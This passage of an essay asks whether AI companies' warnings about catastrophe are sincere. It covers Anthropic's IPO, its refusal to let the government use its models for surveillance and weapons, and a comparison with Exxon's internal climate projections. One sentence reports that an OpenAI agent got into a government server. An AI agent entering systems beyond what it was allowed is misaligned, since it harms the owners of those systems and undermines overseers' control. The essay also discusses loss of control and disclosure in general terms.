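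Kornbluh is struck that Anthropic could issue these warnings and still go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But investors may have believed the warnings and bought shares anyway. As thezvi notes, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Buyers lose nothing extra by ignoring an outcome in which nobody could collect, so the share price provides almost no evidence about the chance of extinction.

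The document also describes a dispute with the government that cost Anthropic business. The company had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, which could have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere. The refusal is much stronger evidence of sincerity than any written warning about extinction, though it concerns what people might do with AI rather than AI escaping their control.

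Whether Anthropic makes such choices again depends mainly on a few people. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Through a company, its founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters. New shareholders therefore can't easily force the founders to put profit first or to be careful.

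### Exxon's projections

Tests like these apply only to what a company chooses to say, and the oil company Exxon knew more than it said. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected every known projection of global temperature that the company's scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003 and compared them with the warming that followed. Between 63 and 83 percent were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The projections averaged 0.2 °C of warming per decade and were as good as those of academic and government scientists. For much of this period, Exxon publicly stressed the uncertainty of climate science. The company denies that it misled the public.

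AI developers have mostly done the opposite of Exxon by talking about catastrophe more than most governments do, but they resemble it in being less open about specifics. Anthropic warned publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated the speedup. OpenAI often spoke about agents that might escape control, but it waited at least 29 days to tell Australia that an agent had got into a government server.

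The comparison with Exxon also fails because the danger from AI is less well understood. Exxon's scientists could use established physics to calculate how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause. No comparable theory connects a model's size or test scores with the chance that people will lose control of it. An AI company's private estimate of that chance might be no better than an outsider's guess, and executives' poor forecasting record is some evidence of this.

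University and government scientists also measured the same atmosphere as Exxon, published similar projections and could contradict the company in public. By contrast, an AI developer keeps its unreleased models, its agents' records and its internal test results on its own computers. Supran and colleagues could check Exxon's projections against a public temperature record, but anyone checking OpenAI's or Anthropic's projections would first need the company's consent or a legal power to demand its files.
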